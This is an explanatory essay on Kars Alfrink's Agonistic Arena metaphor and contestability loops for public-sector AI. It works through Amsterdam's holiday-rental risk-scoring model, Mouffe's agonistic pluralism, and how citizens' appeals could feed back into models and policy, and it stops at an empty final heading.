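# The Agonistic Arena and contestability loops: Kars Alfrink's metaphor for public AI

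## Contestable public AI and the Amsterdam rental case

The Agonistic Arena is a metaphor for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) by governments. It pictures a public AI system as a space where the people who run it and the people who live with its decisions treat conflict as productive. Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, derived the metaphor from Chantal Mouffe's political theory with five Delft colleagues, Ianus Keller, Mireia Yurrita Semperena, Denis Bulygin, Gerd Kortuem and Neelke Doorn. They built it into an infographic and tried the result out on 18 professional designers. Their paper, *Envisioning Contestability Loops* (2024), appeared in the design journal *She Ji* and is also chapter 5 of Alfrink's doctoral dissertation, *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, defended on 23 May 2024.

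In this work, public AI means adaptive data analysis that supports, augments or automates public-sector decisions. "Adaptive" means that feedback can adjust the parameters of the analysis, as when a model learns from old case files. Governments use such systems in child protection, housing, health, social benefits, security and taxation. A decision subject is a person whom a decision significantly affects, such as someone who is fined. A human controller is the official who reviews or uses the system's output when deciding the case.

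A contestable system is open and responsive to dispute throughout its life. A system with a complaints form that nobody acts on is open but not responsive. A system's life includes its design and development, and in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022), Alfrink and colleagues had already called for human intervention at those stages as well as after a decision.

Amsterdam's parking enforcement is a small example. Camera cars drive through the city, and software reads number plates and checks for a payment or permit. The city realised only after the cars were on the road that some drivers without either had a good reason to stop, such as unloading at the kerb. It then added a human review of each suspected violation and a website where drivers can see the photographs behind a fine and object to it.

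### The rental system

The designers in the 2024 study worked on a different Amsterdam system for catching illegal vacation rentals. Residents may let their home to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must report the rental to the municipality. Neighbours who suspect a breach can report the address. Inspectors have limited time, so in early 2020 the city announced a pilot of a model that would help staff pick out the most suspicious reports.

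The procedure starts with such a report. Software then gathers data on the address from the population register, the buildings register and the city's own files on illegal rentals over the past five years. A random forest model estimates the probability of fraud by averaging the estimates of many decision trees. Each tree learns from a random part of the data and sorts cases by a series of splits, such as whether the floor area is above a certain value.

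A method with the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) next works out which features of the case pushed the score up or down. It comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each of them adds. Here the features are the players and the score is the winnings. For feature i, out of a set N of n features, the contribution is:

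φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where v(S) is the score to expect when only the features in S are known. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature i joins the others. The first is a weight, which gives every order in which the features could join an equal say. The contributions add up to the gap between this address's score and the average score. To take invented figures, suppose the average score is 0.30 and one flat scores 0.70. SHAP might credit +0.25 to earlier cases at the address, +0.20 to the floor area and −0.05 to the date when the occupants moved in.

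A civil servant sees the report, the score and these contributions, and decides whether to investigate. If so, enforcement officers visit the property and send their findings to an enforcement lawyer, who decides whether there is a violation. Fines ran from €8,700 to €21,750, according to Alfrink. These fines can be far out of proportion for an honest mistake, such as a forgotten registration number.

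*Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, describes the model as having a substantial influence on the order in which staff handle reports. The model does not issue fines. The entry also lists the city's precautions, which include appointing someone to monitor the algorithm, writing work instructions and arranging staff workshops on the risks of relying on algorithms. These precautions help officials but give residents no way to challenge the score, and Alfrink and colleagues conclude that the system as designed lacks contestability.

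Alfrink and colleagues found the vacation rental case by searching Amsterdam's algorithm register for a system that scores people or addresses for risk, a practice behind several public scandals. The best-known Dutch example at the time was SyRI, which searched government records for people who resembled known benefit fraudsters. A Dutch court ruled against it in February 2020. That month, DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that legal experts thought councils could keep using algorithms, provided they were transparent and limited in their approach. Alfrink and colleagues chose vacation rentals for their workshops because they wanted a problem that had real stakes, that people could relate to, and that was not too polarizing.

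Amsterdam never completed the pilot. The pandemic interrupted it, and then new legislation required hosts to have a permit and a registration number, which made it more practical to search rental websites automatically for offenders than to wait for neighbours to complain. The Algorithm Register now lists the system as out of use. It gives the start date as July 2022, but the dissertation gives July 2020, so it is unclear how long any part of the system ran. Designers therefore have a realistic procedure to improve, but no record of residents disputing its scores.

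### From autonomy to contestability

Alfrink bases the case for contestability on autonomy, which the philosopher Carina Prunkl defines as a person's effective ability to govern their own life. Autonomy in this sense requires both authenticity, which is holding beliefs and values that are one's own, and agency, which is being able to act on them.

The dissertation takes its test for whether a system respects autonomy from Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham's book *Algorithms and Autonomy*. A system passes if the people subject to it could reasonably endorse it. That depends on how reliable the system is, whether it judges people on things they are responsible for, how much is at stake, and how the burdens fall across groups.

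The rental model does badly on responsibility because it uses inputs people can't control, such as date of birth and, for most tenants, the number of floors in their building. The dissertation also lists gender and family composition as inputs, but the register entry does not. The stakes are also high, since a visit from inspectors is unpleasant even when no fine follows.

Rubel and his co-authors also require that people have enough information to carry out their plans and to evaluate their own circumstances. A resident who knows neither that a neighbour has reported them nor that a model has rated the report as high-risk cannot evaluate their circumstances, and will not expect the inspectors.

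Another of Alfrink's cases suggests that giving people information is not enough. An experimental display on Amsterdam's charging points for electric cars explained the current charging speed to drivers. Drivers still found it inadequate, partly because the information came at the wrong time and in the wrong form, and partly because they had no control over what the charging point did.

The case for letting people challenge a system, as well as informing them about it, also assumes that systems will make mistakes nobody has foreseen. Alfrink draws this premise from two sources. Tad Hirsch and colleagues, who studied software that graded psychotherapists' counselling sessions, found that the therapists wanted to be able to dispute its reports, and argued that models will always be fallible. David Collingridge, who wrote on the control of technology, argued that societies decide about new technologies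 without knowing their effects, and should therefore keep watching for errors and keep their decisions reversible. If designers cannot catch every error beforehand, the person affected by one is often the first to know of it and needs a way to get it corrected.

This seems a good argument for letting people appeal, though an appeal can repair only some of the faults that the endorsement test identifies. A resident can use one to correct a wrong moving-in date. But an appeal can't make the resident responsible for their date of birth, and if the model should not use dates of birth at all, winning one case leaves the fault in place for everyone else. People also need to be able to dispute the choice of data, and perhaps the policy behind it, which is the practical reason for defining contestability over a system's whole life.

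### Explanation and justification

Alfrink also considers what people need to be told in order to contest a decision, using Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer's distinction between explanation and justification. An explanation describes how a decision was reached, while a justification gives reasons why it is desirable. Henin and Le Métayer observe that people who contest a decision are often claiming that it is undesirable in some way, not merely that it is incorrect.

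Suppose the city had sent the SHAP figures, which in fact only staff were to see, to the resident of the invented flat described above. The resident would learn that floor area added 0.20 to the score, and could ask for a correction if the register had the area wrong. If the register was right, there would be no error to correct. The resident might still feel that the size of a home is a poor reason to send inspectors, but the figures would include no justification for using size that the resident could challenge.

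Now suppose the city adds the justification that large flats made up most of the confirmed violations in the past five years, and that inspectors should go where they are likely to find the most. The resident can reply that the confirmed violations came from places where neighbours complained, so the model may have learned where people complain rather than where they break the rules. The resident might be wrong, but the city has now made a claim that somebody there has to defend.

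SHAP is even less relevant to some other disputes. In early 2020, Amsterdam had to withdraw €400,000 in holiday-rental fines after the highest Dutch court found them illegal, DutchNews.nl reported. Whether the city may impose a fine at all is a legal question, which a list of feature contributions cannot help answer.

Later work has taken up the same distinction. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that contesting a decision requires transparency about its rationale as well as about the system. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, go further, arguing that justifiability supports contestability better than transparency does.

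There is less agreement on what a justification has to achieve. Muralidharan and Savulescu think it should help people understand why a decision is correct. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, describe reasons that aim to make the decision acceptable to the person who receives it. Meeting the second aim doesn't guarantee meeting the first, because a city could give bad reasons that residents accept. For contestability, it is probably safer to treat a justification as a claim open to challenge, whether or not it persuades anyone.

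Joel Walmsley, whom Alfrink cites, argues that people can contest a decision without understanding exactly how a system made it. A resident who was abroad for a year and let nobody into the flat can say so and prove it without knowing what a random forest is.

### Why a metaphor as well as guidelines

By 2024 Alfrink and colleagues already had a framework for contestable AI, with lists of features to build and practices to follow. They worried that turning principles into guidelines makes them more specific but less useful for orientation. Practitioners may also read a guideline differently from the people who wrote it, and the resulting design can then work against the original intent. As a hypothetical example, a designer following the guideline "explain decisions to the subject" could make a system less contestable by writing a friendly, well-illustrated letter that convinces residents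 that objecting is pointless.

To convey the intent itself, Alfrink and colleagues turned to a theory of Donald Schön, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His essay *Generative metaphor* (Schön, 1993), first published in 1979, describes metaphor as carrying a way of seeing from one domain of experience to another, which creates new perspectives on the world. A metaphor is generative when seeing one thing as another yields a new diagnosis and new remedies, whereas many metaphors only restate what people already thought.

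*Generative metaphor and policy-making*, an encyclopedia article from the Union of International Associations, summarises Schön's social policy example of slum housing. American planners in the 1950s saw a slum as a blight, a disease of the city, so the obvious remedy seemed to be to cut out the diseased part and replace it with new housing, parks and shops. Others, following the sociologist Herbert Gans, saw the same streets as a natural community with its own informal networks. On that view, demolition harmed the community, and policy should protect and strengthen what was there.

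Schön thought more facts would not have settled the matter, because each side had already selected its facts through its metaphor. A planner counts decaying buildings, while a sociologist counts neighbours who look after each other's children. He therefore thought the main difficulty of social policy lay more in how people set problems than in how they solve them.

Schön was also wary of such metaphors. People already think in them, mostly without noticing, and when a problem and its cure seem obvious, that is a sign they are relying on one. He advises making the metaphor explicit and examining where it fits the situation and where it does not. Alfrink and colleagues do part of this when they argue that researchers on contestable AI have been thinking in terms of an arena all along. They then offer the metaphor to designers as a guide, which is riskier given Schön's warning. They defend this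 by arguing that designers cannot avoid metaphors and should choose them consciously. By Schön's standard, the Arena is generative only if it leads designers to find a different fault in something like the rental system, and propose a different repair, than they would have without it.

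## From agonistic pluralism to the Agonistic Arena

The Arena draws designers' attention to a shortage of conflict as a problem. The idea comes from the Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracies need more open disagreement than most theorists allow. She calls her position agonistic pluralism, after the Greek word *agon*, meaning a contest. In her view, democracy should turn enemies into legitimate adversaries and should not aim for full consensus.

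### Enemies and adversaries

Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, distinguishes "the political", which is the antagonism inherent in human relations, from "politics", which is the practices and institutions people use to try to create order and live together despite that antagonism. Better institutions can therefore change the form of conflict but can't remove it.

Mouffe thinks people always form political groups by marking off an "us" from a "them", but that a democracy can influence whether "they" are enemies or adversaries. People want to destroy an enemy, whereas they fight an adversary's ideas without questioning the adversary's right to defend them. Mouffe calls a struggle between enemies antagonism and a struggle between adversaries agonism, and she thinks democratic politics should turn antagonism into agonism.

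For Mouffe, adversaries have to share a commitment to liberty and equality. They disagree about what these principles mean and how to apply them, so she calls their agreement a "conflictual consensus". Lowndes and Paxton (2018), in *Can agonism be institutionalised?*, mention abortion policy as one of her examples. Each side could go on opposing the other's view while accepting the other side's right to argue for it. Compromises are possible, but Mouffe regards them as temporary respites.

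Mouffe does not welcome every kind of conflict. In Lowndes and Paxton's summary of *The Democratic Paradox* (2000), enemies are people who reject liberty and equality or threaten the democratic process, and democracies should exclude them, though never permanently. Mouffe keeps this category in "Agonistic Democracy and Populism", a later essay in the magazine *Electra*, where it covers those who reject the conflictual consensus.

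In the interview *Thinking the World Politically*, Mouffe told Oppelt (2014) that the first chapter of her book *Agonistics* (2013) distinguishes her approach from those of other theorists who call themselves agonists. In 2000, she criticized William Connolly and Bonnie Honig for leaving open the possibility of a politics in full harmony with ethics. Mouffe thinks people can tame antagonism but never get rid of it.

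### The dispute with deliberative democracy

Mouffe's main opponents are deliberative democrats, who think political decisions are legitimate when they result from free reasoning among equals. The two leading versions of this view come from John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas. Habermas describes an ideal discussion in which everyone has the same chance to speak and question others, and may challenge the topic and the rules. The closer a real discussion comes to this, the more likely it is to produce a result that everyone affected could accept.

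Mouffe's first argument against this is that no procedure is neutral. Following Ludwig Wittgenstein, she holds that people can follow a rule only if they already largely agree in how they apply it, and that this agreement comes from a shared way of life. Habermas treats people's particular attachments as practical obstacles to the ideal discussion. Mouffe replies that without such attachments there could be no discussion, so the ideal is impossible in principle.

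Mouffe's second argument is that someone has to end the discussion with a decision, which excludes other possibilities. If Amsterdam consults residents for a year and then sends inspectors to the addresses with the highest scores, it has ruled out choosing addresses at random, which some residents may still prefer. Mouffe concludes that every consensus is a temporary stabilisation of power and always excludes something or someone. She adds that those who decide should take responsibility for the exclusion and not hide behind general rules.

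This last point applies well to public AI, where an official can tell a resident that the model ranked their address highly, as though nobody had chosen to use the model. Alfrink's dissertation discusses a similar practice called "agency laundering", a term Rubel and his co-authors use for shifting causal responsibility from oneself to another actor.

Deliberative democrats have a good reply. Habermas presents the ideal discussion as a "regulative idea", a standard for judging real discussions, and does not expect anyone to achieve it. Critics of exclusion also seem to need such a standard, because complaining that tenants had no say in the model implies that they should have had one. The right to challenge the topic and the rules already gives residents plenty of room for dispute. Mouffe also relies on a consensus about liberty and equality.

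In a 2010 Spanish article, Engelken-Jorge argues that Mouffe's appeal to passions and collective identities has no force against the deliberative model and rests on a misguided concept of reason. *Agonism, Democracy, and the Moral Equality of Voice*, an essay in political theory, calls Mouffe's form of agonism fundamentally flawed because of how it treats the dynamic between friends and enemies, though it does not defend a return to consensus. It contrasts this "imperializing" agonism with a "tempered" kind.

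Deliberative theorists seem right that an unattainable ideal can still be useful. Their reply is weaker against Mouffe's point about decisions, because real discussions, even fair ones, usually have to end before everyone agrees.

Alfrink and colleagues are somewhat unfair to deliberative democracy. They associate it with purely factual explanations of AI decisions because they think it treats facts and reason alone as enough to make a case. But Joshua Cohen, a Rawlsian whom Mouffe quotes, asks people to defend institutions with considerations that others have reason to accept, which is a demand for justification.

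Alfrink takes his test for autonomy from Rubel and his colleagues, which is whether people could reasonably endorse a system. This resembles Rawls's principle of legitimacy, which holds that political power is proper only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens may reasonably be expected to endorse. The case for contestable AI therefore starts from an idea close to Rawls's and ends with Mouffe's. Someone can hold both by treating the endorsement test as one reading of liberty and equality, which others may dispute, but doing so gives up part of Mouffe's objection to Rawls.

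### The Arena and its remedies

Alfrink and colleagues summarise several works from before 2024 that applied agonism to technology. Carl DiSalvo, a design scholar, treated technical systems as objects of political design that can create spaces where people confront power relations. Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, described properly agonistic algorithmic decisions as provisional stabilisations of power, much as Mouffe describes consensus. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argued that people should be able to demand that a system compute them differently, or refuse to be computed at all. In the rental case, a resident might ask the city to score their address without using the floor area, or to have an official judge the report without a score.

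Alfrink and colleagues combine these ideas in the Arena. Their diagnosis is that problems with public AI come from too few opportunities for adversarial exchange between the people with a stake in it. They propose four remedies, to which examples from the rental case are easy to add:

- Dispute over the design of the whole system, such as whether the model should use dates of birth.
- Dispute over single decisions, such as sending inspectors to a particular flat.
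- Continuous monitoring, through new channels of feedback between the parties.
- Revisable and reversible arrangements, so that the city can change the model, withdraw it or undo a decision.

The last remedy reflects what agonists call contingency, the idea that any settlement could have been different and may still change. A city that signs a ten-year contract for a model it cannot alter would fail to allow for such change, even if it heard every complaint.

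The image draws on the ancient Greek ideal of democratic competition. Schön advises looking for where a metaphor does not fit. Contestants in Greek games chose to compete, whereas a resident enters the Arena because a neighbour has reported them. Alfrink and colleagues also write of celebrating "all forms of struggle" as productive, which is broader than anything in Mouffe, who wants limits on the kinds of confrontation that count as legitimate. A designer who took the phrase literally would have no reason to keep out false reports that a neighbour files out of spite, since these are a form of struggle too.

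In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) describe the Arena in nearly the same words as before, as a space where people celebrate conflict, but they also link it to transparency. They argue that information about a system is meaningful only if it relates to people's lives, is technically possible to produce, and can be acted on. Contestability helps most obviously with the last condition, because it gives people something to do with what they learn.

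Murray-Rust and colleagues also compare contestation with participation, meaning public involvement in developing AI. As an example of participation, they cite workshops in Finland where residents discussed what would make a public AI service trustworthy. The residents' answers shaped design guidelines on matters such as consent and human review. Contestation also aims to democratise AI, but through structured adversarial processes rather than consensus-building. They note that organisers can co-opt participation and that the parties often have unequal power. They suggest, but do not test, that contestation may be particularly valuable in such cases.

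The distinction is less sharp in practice. Under participation, Murray-Rust and colleagues also describe a welfare system that would let applicants correct their data or ask for a human to decide, and both are ways to contest a decision. The clearest difference is probably that a workshop falls short of its purpose when people fail to agree, while an appeal is designed to handle disagreement.

### The argument in premises

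Alfrink and colleagues do not set out their argument step by step, but it seems to be the following:

1. People cannot fully resolve their conflicts of values over public AI.
2. Conflict is productive when it has legitimate channels.
3. Present public AI systems lack such channels.
4. Therefore, designers should build them.

The first premise is false for some disputes. If the register has the wrong moving-in date, someone can check it and settle the dispute. Other disputes in the rental case are about values. Inspecting more addresses catches more illegal rentals but also disturbs more innocent residents, and people who want quiet streets may never agree with people who want inspectors to leave them alone. Mouffe would say this conflict has no rational solution. The argument also works with the weaker claim that people will disagree for as long as the city uses the model, which a deliberative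 democrat could accept too. Mouffe's stronger claim matters mainly for how long the channels should stay open. If disagreement is permanent, a city should keep them open even in years when nobody complains.

The second premise combines two claims about the effects of conflict. One is Mouffe's claim that open confrontation between political positions prevents apathy and keeps people from turning to extremists. According to Lowndes and Paxton, she attributes the success of the French National Front to the similarity of its mainstream rivals, Jacques Chirac and Lionel Jospin, whom she likened to Coca-Cola and Pepsi. Even if she is right about France, this is little evidence about the effects of appeals against inspectors' visits.

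Legitimate channels can also make hostility worse. Lowndes and Paxton discuss the 2016 Brexit referendum, which gave British voters a clear choice between two sides. Hate crimes rose by 41% in the month after it, according to a Home Office report they cite. Lowndes and Paxton blame the lack of good information and of places for respectful argument. On their account, a legitimate channel needs these too if it is to turn enemies into adversaries.

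The other claim is that disputes reveal errors. This comes more from Hirsch and Collingridge, the sources of Alfrink's premise about unforeseen mistakes, than from Mouffe. It is also easier to believe of a system like the rental model, since a wrongly suspected resident often knows facts that the city does not. This doesn't mean more conflict is always better. Disputes take time, and residents with money or legal training may be better at pursuing them, in which case the errors they reveal will mostly be those that affect these residents.

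The third premise is only partly true, because Dutch residents already had some channels for objecting. Amsterdam's drivers can object to parking fines online, a court had struck down some of the city's holiday-rental fines, and citizens can vote out a council. But these channels mostly deal with the final fine or with city policy in general. Residents had no comparable way to dispute the steps in the middle of the procedure, such as the score or the choice of data.

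The conclusion also places a lot of responsibility on designers. They can design an appeal form and a screen for the official who reads it, but only a legislature or a city can require that official to answer. Alfrink and colleagues partly account for this, because they hope the metaphor will guide everyone who shapes a system, including people who wouldn't call themselves designers.

### Objections from political theory

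Lowndes and Paxton discuss one of the main published criticisms of agonism, its "institutional deficit". Critics complain that agonists attack other people's institutions but rarely propose their own. The political theorist Ed Wingenbach called Mouffe's and Connolly's recommendations "frustratingly shallow". The reason may be deeper than neglect, because every institution limits contestation in some way. A right to appeal within six weeks, for instance, settles who may appeal, against what and by when. If agonists want everything to stay open to challenge, any arena they build seems to violate that principle.

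Lowndes and Paxton answer that this exaggerates how fixed institutions are. People keep an institution going by interpreting its rules, and they also adapt and resist them. Lowndes and Paxton therefore argue that reformers should make the process of designing institutions agonistic, rather than look for an agonistic institution. They want that process to matter as much as its outcome, to involve many people, and to suit its local context. It should also be open to challenge and always provisional. One of their examples is participatory budgeting in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where residents collectively rank spending priorities. The city did not write the procedure into municipal law, so people can restructure or abandon it.

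This example is worrying for an appeal procedure. A resident facing a fine of €8,700 would want the right to appeal set in law, so that the city cannot abandon it when appeals become inconvenient. A workable arena probably needs a few firm rules that only legislation can change, such as a duty to answer, while the model and the policy stay easier to revise. This is a reasonable compromise with agonism. Lowndes and Paxton leave open how to set up agonistic institutions without repeating the domination that agonists oppose, and what to do about citizens who refuse to listen to the other side.

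Two further objections come from applying Mouffe's theory to the rental case, not from a published critic. One is that the state both runs the arena and competes in it. Amsterdam would set the deadlines, choose what to disclose and employ the person who reviews the appeal, while defending its own decision. This is harder to solve under Mouffe's theory because she denies that neutral procedures exist, so anyone who accepts her view cannot simply call for a neutral referee.

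A partial answer is that the state is not a single body. Dutch courts ruled against the national government over SyRI and against Amsterdam over its fines. A referee can be useful without being perfectly neutral, as long as the city doesn't control them and they can overrule it. Alfrink and colleagues' definition of the Arena does not include a referee, and designers would do well to add one. This would borrow the ideal of impartiality from the deliberative side.

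The other objection is that Mouffe's adversaries are groups with collective passions who want to change how society works, while a person who appeals is usually alone. A resident appealing a fine may know nobody else in the same position and may only want the fine cancelled. If the city cancels it, the balance of power between the city and its residents stays much the same.

Other agonists may be more helpful here. Lowndes and Paxton explain that Connolly and James Tully see citizens as interconnected individuals, where Mouffe sees opposing groups. They give Tully's maxim as "always listen to the other side". This approach suits a hearing between one resident and one official but helps less with unequal power. The alternative is to help people who appeal find each other. Murray-Rust and colleagues want transparency to help people realise they belong to a group that a system discriminates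 against. A tenant who learns that hundreds of others in tall buildings have also appealed has found an "us", and together they can demand that the city remove the number of floors from the model.

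## How contestability loops carry a dispute back into a system

A contestability loop is a channel through which a dispute can change a decision, or the system or policy behind it. If tenants want the city to remove an input from its model, for example, their demand has to reach someone who can change the model. Alfrink and colleagues gave their designers an infographic, "Contestability Loops for Public AI", that maps the routes such a demand could take. It combines a framework from 2022 with a diagram from 2023.

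### The two sources

The 2022 framework came out of a systematic literature review. It lists six development practices and five features of a contestable system:

- Built-in safeguards, with which developers limit what the system can do.
- Interactive controls, with which human controllers correct or override its output and decision subjects respond to it.
- Explanations of decisions, for the people subject to them.
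- Intervention requests, with which decision subjects ask a human to look again. Third parties can also make them on behalf of individuals or groups.
- Tools for scrutiny, with which decision subjects and third parties inspect the system.

Most of the literature behind the framework was theoretical, and Alfrink and his colleagues acknowledged a year later that nobody had validated it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) explored what contestability would require of a city government, using a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that spots rubbish in the street. In the video, people feel spied on, the software mistakes other objects for rubbish, and the model goes out of date. Residents raise these problems with a city representative, and the city improves the system, for instance by having a person check the images before collectors set out. The researchers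 showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI and interviewed them about the obstacles to building such a system.

From the interviews they assembled a "five loops model". Its backbone is representative democracy. Citizens elect policy-makers, developers turn policy into software, and the software makes or informs decisions about citizens. The five loops give citizens further ways to influence this process:

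| Loop | Who acts | What goes in | What can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1: appeals | Decision subjects and human controllers | An objection to one decision | That decision |
| L2: participation in development | Citizens and developers | Views on the system's design | The software |
| L3: participation in policy-making | Citizens and policy-makers | Views on the policy | The policy, and later the software |
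| L4: monitoring for developers | Reviewers and developers | Patterns across many appeals | The software |
| L5: monitoring for policy-makers | Reviewers and policy-makers | Patterns across many appeals | The policy |

L4 and L5 are second-order loops because they respond to patterns across many appeals. They are separate because developers can't always fix a fault themselves. Civil servants pointed out that a complaint may really concern a policy, which has to change before the software can. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that a fully contestable system needs all five loops, and found that Amsterdam had concentrated on L1 and L2.

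### The parts of the infographic

The infographic starts from a system already in use. A model makes a prediction from incoming data. Either software turns the prediction into a decision, or a human controller considers the prediction and then decides. Alfrink and colleagues add five parts around this process.

Interactive controls are used before the decision. The controller or the decision subject sees the prediction, adds or corrects information, and gets an adjusted prediction. This changes the score in a single case. In Amsterdam's rental system, only staff were to see the score, so residents would need access to it before they could use such controls.

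Intervention requests come after the decision and correspond to L1. They have four steps:

1. Explanation: the decision subject asks about the decision, and learns how the operators reached it and why they consider it desirable. The second half of this is a justification.
2. Channel for voice: the decision subject uses a channel, such as a website or a phone line, to object.
3. Arena for debate: the decision subject and the human controller exchange arguments. The legal scholar Claudio Sarra had argued that putting a human in the process is not enough if the two cannot have such an exchange.
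4. Obligation to respond: the controller has to reconsider the decision and answer. This means that decisions must be reversible, or at least repairable.

The controller has to respond but does not have to agree. In the infographic, the same controller argues with the decision subject and reconsiders the decision, so no independent party judges the appeal at this stage.

Monitoring covers loops L4 and L5. The operators keep all appeals in an archive, which an automated process searches for patterns. If a pattern meets certain conditions, the process alerts a human reviewer, who decides what to do. A report then goes to developers and policy-makers, who can change the software or the policy.

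Tools for scrutiny are public resources that explain and justify the system as a whole. Decision subjects, journalists and civil society organisations can use them to learn that a system exists and how it works. The tools change nothing by themselves, but they give people material to use in the other loops. Amsterdam's Algorithm Register is a partial example. In the camera car study, Alfrink and colleagues thought the city cared more about explaining its systems than justifying them.

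The last part, policy and system development, contains L2 and L3 as well as elections. The legislature and the executive negotiate policy, and civil servants turn it into requirements for developers and guidance for the officials who use the system. A city can therefore change its decisions without modifying the model, for example by telling staff to ignore scores below a certain level.

The infographic leaves out two elements of the 2022 framework. It gives built-in safeguards no place of their own, perhaps because they work without anyone raising a dispute. The more important omission is that only the decision subject makes intervention requests in the infographic, whereas the framework also allowed third parties to make them.

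### An invented dispute

Suppose a host in Amsterdam lets her flat to tourists for 18 nights a year, under the limit of 30, and lends it to relatives for several more weeks. A neighbour mistakes the relatives for tourists and reports her. This is the third such report, and inspectors found nothing wrong after the first two. The model still gives her address a score of 0.70, because in this invented version it counts every earlier report as a case, whether or not inspectors confirmed it. An official opens an investigation, and inspectors visit her again.

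Interactive controls might have prevented the visit by letting the official mark the first two reports as unfounded. The score might then have dropped to about 0.45, and the official might not have acted on the third report.

After the visit, the host appeals (L1). The city explains that earlier cases at her address raised the score, and justifies this by saying that violations are more likely at addresses with a history. She objects through a website and attaches her booking records. In the debate she argues that mistaken reports should not count as a history of violations. The official agrees, closes the investigation and apologises. These steps are a repair, because an inspection cannot be reversed.

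She has won her appeal, but the model has not changed. The city now has three reports on file for her address instead of two, so the next complaint may well produce an even higher score. Neither she nor any other host in her position is safer from a fourth visit.

Suppose the city opens 900 investigations in a year, 300 of them at addresses with earlier unconfirmed reports. Hosts win 45 appeals in this group and 15 among the other 600 addresses, so successful appeals follow 15% of investigations in the first group and 2.5% in the second. The search has to count investigations as well as appeals, because the larger number of successful appeals in the first group could mean only that inspectors had visited more of those addresses. The sixfold difference in rates triggers an alert, and the reviewer reads the cases and discovers that the model treats complaints as violations.

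Through L4, developers can make the model count only confirmed violations, retrain it, and rescore open reports. Through L5, the council can consider whether the city should send inspectors on the word of one neighbour at all. It might require a second piece of evidence, such as an online advertisement. Hosts and neighbours could take part in these decisions through L2 and L3. They might have caught the problem before the launch if someone had asked how the model counted reports.

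Even if all this works, a city that learned only from appeals would hear a lot about false alarms and little about missed violations, because hosts who are wrongly investigated have a reason to appeal and hosts who rent illegally without getting caught do not. The city might then make its model too lenient. Neighbours disturbed by the noise would need another way to be heard, such as L2 or L3.

### Where the loops can break

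Monitoring only works on disputes that people bring. The Amsterdam civil servants noted that people may not know an algorithm was involved in a decision, and that existing procedures can be costly and stressful and still rely heavily on paper mail. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods also report more stray rubbish than residents of poorer ones, and get better service as a result. Civil servants call this "reporting inequality", and it made some of them wary of changing systems in response to individual reports. In the invented case, the search could therefore miss a fault that mainly affected tenants who speak little Dutch.

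Other experts worry about too many appeals. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025), which Alfrink co-authored, reports interviews with 14 European experts in the regulation and design of AI. The experts discussed a French algorithm for detecting welfare fraud and sorted cards describing ways to explain and contest decisions. One predicted that institutions that did this properly would be "submerged by requests and contestation". An Amsterdam civil servant raised a similar concern, pointing to freedom of information requests, where staff were two years behind. The two worries are compatible, since an office can receive more appeals than it can handle from a confident minority and none from everyone else.

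Even when people do complain, the city may not see a pattern in their complaints. When the interviews took place in 2022, Amsterdam's software for managing system faults accepted reports from human controllers but not directly from citizens. The city also had no way to use citizens' feedback to retrain its models. Responsibility was so fragmented that complaints were often not acted on adequately. One civil servant said the city was quick to treat a complaining citizen as difficult, when ten similar complaints should make it suspect that something was wrong.

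These interviews are good evidence of what staff saw as obstacles, but ten of the 17 interviewees worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilots. People who run systems every day might name other problems. Alfrink and colleagues also consider Amsterdam relatively advanced, so many cities probably have further to go.

A government's own monitoring may not be enough. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, describe how Australians exposed the errors and illegality of robodebt, a government scheme that automated the recovery of welfare debts. This took direct complaints, a social media campaign, a whistleblower, class actions, an ombudsman, several Senate inquiries and a Royal Commission. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about private AI companies, but much of their argument applies to governments too. They observe that appeal procedures centre on individuals,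 many of whom lack the time or resources to use them. They argue that effective contestation requires groups that can organise, separate bodies that check each other's power, and independent sources of information for the public.

The experts in Schmude and colleagues' study also thought that individual appeals mostly serve the person who brings them, and that collective action, such as a class action, is better for disputing a pattern of decisions. L4 and L5 partly meet this objection by turning many separate appeals into evidence of a common fault. But the city holds and interprets the archive. It would help to let tenants' organisations appeal on people's behalf, as the 2022 framework allowed, and to give them access to an anonymised archive.

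Another weakness is that the infographic requires a response only to appeals. Developers or policy-makers could receive a monitoring report with the reviewer's finding about the rental model and do nothing. Civil servants described a similar gap after elections, when a new city government changes policy but nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old one. Some of them wanted all reports about algorithmic systems to be public, or at least open to the municipal council. A deadline for a written reply would be a sensible addition. The reviewer may also need protection, since the job involves finding fault with an employer's system. Cohen and Suzor recommend protecting people in comparable positions at companies from arbitrary dismissal.

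Sometimes the city cannot make the change itself. Amsterdam has the most control over systems it builds, and less when it buys a service or subsidises another organisation to carry out a policy. Tenders typically last three years, and civil servants described cases where the city learned something about responsible use but had to wait for the next tender to act on it. If a supplier ran the rental model under such a contract, hosts might keep receiving needless visits for years after the reviewer had found the cause. Contracts can allow for changes during their term, and Cohen and Suzor suggest letting public interest groups go to court over public-sector AI contracts.

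Most of these obstacles concern staff, contracts and habits, which a designer cannot fix by adding a feature. More recent work has turned to these organisational problems. Alfrink (2025) presented "Exploring DevOps Practices as Sites for AI Contestability" at the Dutch conference ICT.OPEN. In DevOps, the people who build software also help to run it and update it often, so an L4 report would have to fit into those routines to have any effect. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) similarly proposes looking beyond the system to organisational culture.

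### Does legitimacy rise over time?

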